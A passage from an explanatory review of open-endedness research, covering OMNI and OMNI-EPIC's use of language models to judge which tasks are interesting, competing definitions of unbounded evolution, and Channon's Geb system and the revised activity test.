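In 2023, Jenny Zhang, Lehman, Stanley and Clune proposed OMNI, which uses a language model to judge which tasks would be interesting given what the agent can already do. It combines this judgement with learning progress, so that the agent practises tasks that are both interesting and currently learnable. In simulated worlds including Crafter, a survival game, agents learned more this way than with randomly chosen tasks or with learning progress alone. The comparison with learning progress alone is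 more informative because it removes only the judgement of interest. But the researchers had deliberately added many dull variations to the Crafter tasks, so there were many tasks for OMNI to filter out.

OMNI-EPIC, a 2024 successor to OMNI, uses a language model to invent tasks and write the code for their environments. When its developers removed either the archive of earlier tasks or the judgement of whether a task is interesting, the tasks became less varied.

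One objection is that language models learned what is interesting from human writing. OMNI has no fixed task, but it has something like a fixed standard as long as it uses the same model to judge what is interesting. People's taste for symmetry may have influenced Picbreeder in a similar way. Berdica and colleagues acknowledge that using DINOv2 may bias their own definition of novelty towards natural images.

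Some such judgement may be unavoidable, because trivial differences are endless and a search has to ignore most of them. Judging what is interesting also leaves far more directions open than setting a target does. It can still rule out directions that people find dull but that would have proved fruitful, which is the fault Lehman and Stanley find with objectives. The judgement has little effect on efficiency. It can reduce idle search, but an agent gets no credit for solving an interesting task with less energy.

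### What counts as open-ended

Whether any artificial system has achieved unbounded growth depends partly on what has to grow. *Towards Large-Scale Simulations of Open-Ended Evolution in Continuous Cellular Automata* (2023) defines open-endedness as the hypothetical ability to produce continuous novelty "and/or increasing complexity". Writers disagree on whether novelty is enough, and López-Díaz and colleagues distinguish those who accept a steady supply of new forms from those who also require complexity to rise without a preset limit.

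A world of programs exactly 80 instructions long illustrates the difference. With 32 instructions to choose from, there are 32⁸⁰ (about 10¹²⁰) possible programs, so the world could keep producing new ones for longer than any computer will run. But by Standish's measure, no program could have a complexity above 80.

*Formal Definitions of Unbounded Evolution and Innovation Reveal Universal Mechanisms* (2016) takes a different approach for finite systems, comparing what a system does when it interacts with its surroundings to what it could do in isolation. Three cells that are each on or off have only eight combined states, so under one unchanging rule they must start repeating within eight steps. If their surroundings keep changing the rule, they can go longer without repeating. The researchers tested their definitions on automata of three to seven cells. A system this small could count as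 unbounded even if it contained nothing most biologists would recognise as adaptation.

López-Díaz and colleagues propose a measure that rises when a system keeps entering different lasting cycles. It is zero both for a system that settles into one cycle and for one that never repeats itself. They applied it to random Boolean networks, whose nodes switch on or off according to fixed rules. Among regular networks with few to moderately many connections, those that occasionally switched at random between sets of rules scored highest. No selection took place in these networks, so this kind of sustained novelty doesn't require a target or competition.

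### The dispute over Geb

Bedau and colleagues suspected in 1998 that no artificial system had reached class 3. *Diversity Evolution* describes the creative artificial systems examined up to then as bounded. The main opposing claim comes from Alastair Channon, who first made it for his own system, Geb, in *Passing the ALife test* (2001).

Geb is a grid of 20 by 20 squares in which agents move, fight and reproduce. Evolved neural networks control the agents and take their inputs from the networks of nearby agents. Nobody scores the agents, and in normal operation births and deaths result only from what the agents do to each other. In every run, the first type to dominate turned in circles while trying to fight and mate at the same time. Other agents then evolved that picked up this type's signals, turned to face it and attacked.

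In *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents*, Channon applied the activity test to the genetic rules that build these networks. Geb passed, and Channon then found faults in the test. The shadow evolves separately from the start, so after millions of steps it may no longer resemble the system it should be shadowing. A single rule that survives for ever can also raise the mean activity without limit, even if all the others soon disappear.

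He therefore reset the shadow to match the real population every 1,000 steps and relied on the median as well as the mean. A rule now gains a point when it survives an interval in the real run but not in the shadow, and loses one when the reverse happens. If a useful rule is present at all 100 checks in the real run, but random selection eliminates it from the shadow in 30 of the intervals, its score is 30. A rule that makes no difference to survival disappears about equally often from both, so its score stays near zero.

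In a typical run of the revised test, median activity kept rising and new rules kept proving useful. Of 20 runs, three effectively died out and two stagnated because the only remaining species stopped reproducing. Channon blames these failures on the small population, which can't exceed 400. He also cites experiments by Stout and Spector, who tried and failed to make deliberately unlifelike systems pass the revised test. Their results are some evidence that the test is sound, though an unlifelike system might still pass it in some other way.

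The result provides little evidence about complexity, because Channon limited each network to 20 neurons, so activity could keep rising without any growth in network size beyond that. He also found it impossible in practice to understand the later behaviours, or even to identify new ones. *Biomaker CA* (2023) leaves open whether Geb is really open-ended, and argues that Geb's simple environment offers no clear path to more interesting worlds.

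Geb's genomes also contain a lot of unused material. In long ones, the vast majority of the rules that the program can read never help to build the network. But the useful rules often occur in many copies, and if a mutation breaks one copy, another can take over, so some of the material that looks idle serves as a backup.

Channon (2019), in *Maximum Individual Complexity is Indefinitely Scalable in Geb*, tested how complexity changed when he raised the limits on world size and number of neurons. The complexity of the most complex individuals levelled off when he raised only one limit, but when he raised both, it kept increasing as far as he could test, in runs that took years and included billions of reproductions. He noted that Geb was still the only system to have passed the enhanced version of the activity test.

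However, the increase was logarithmic. Maximum complexity rose with the logarithm of the population limit or the neuron limit, whichever was lower, so each doubling of both added about the same amount. If raising both limits from 400 to 800 adds one unit of complexity, the next unit requires raising them to 1,600, and the tenth to 409,600. Geb's complexity can keep growing like this only if someone keeps doubling both limits.
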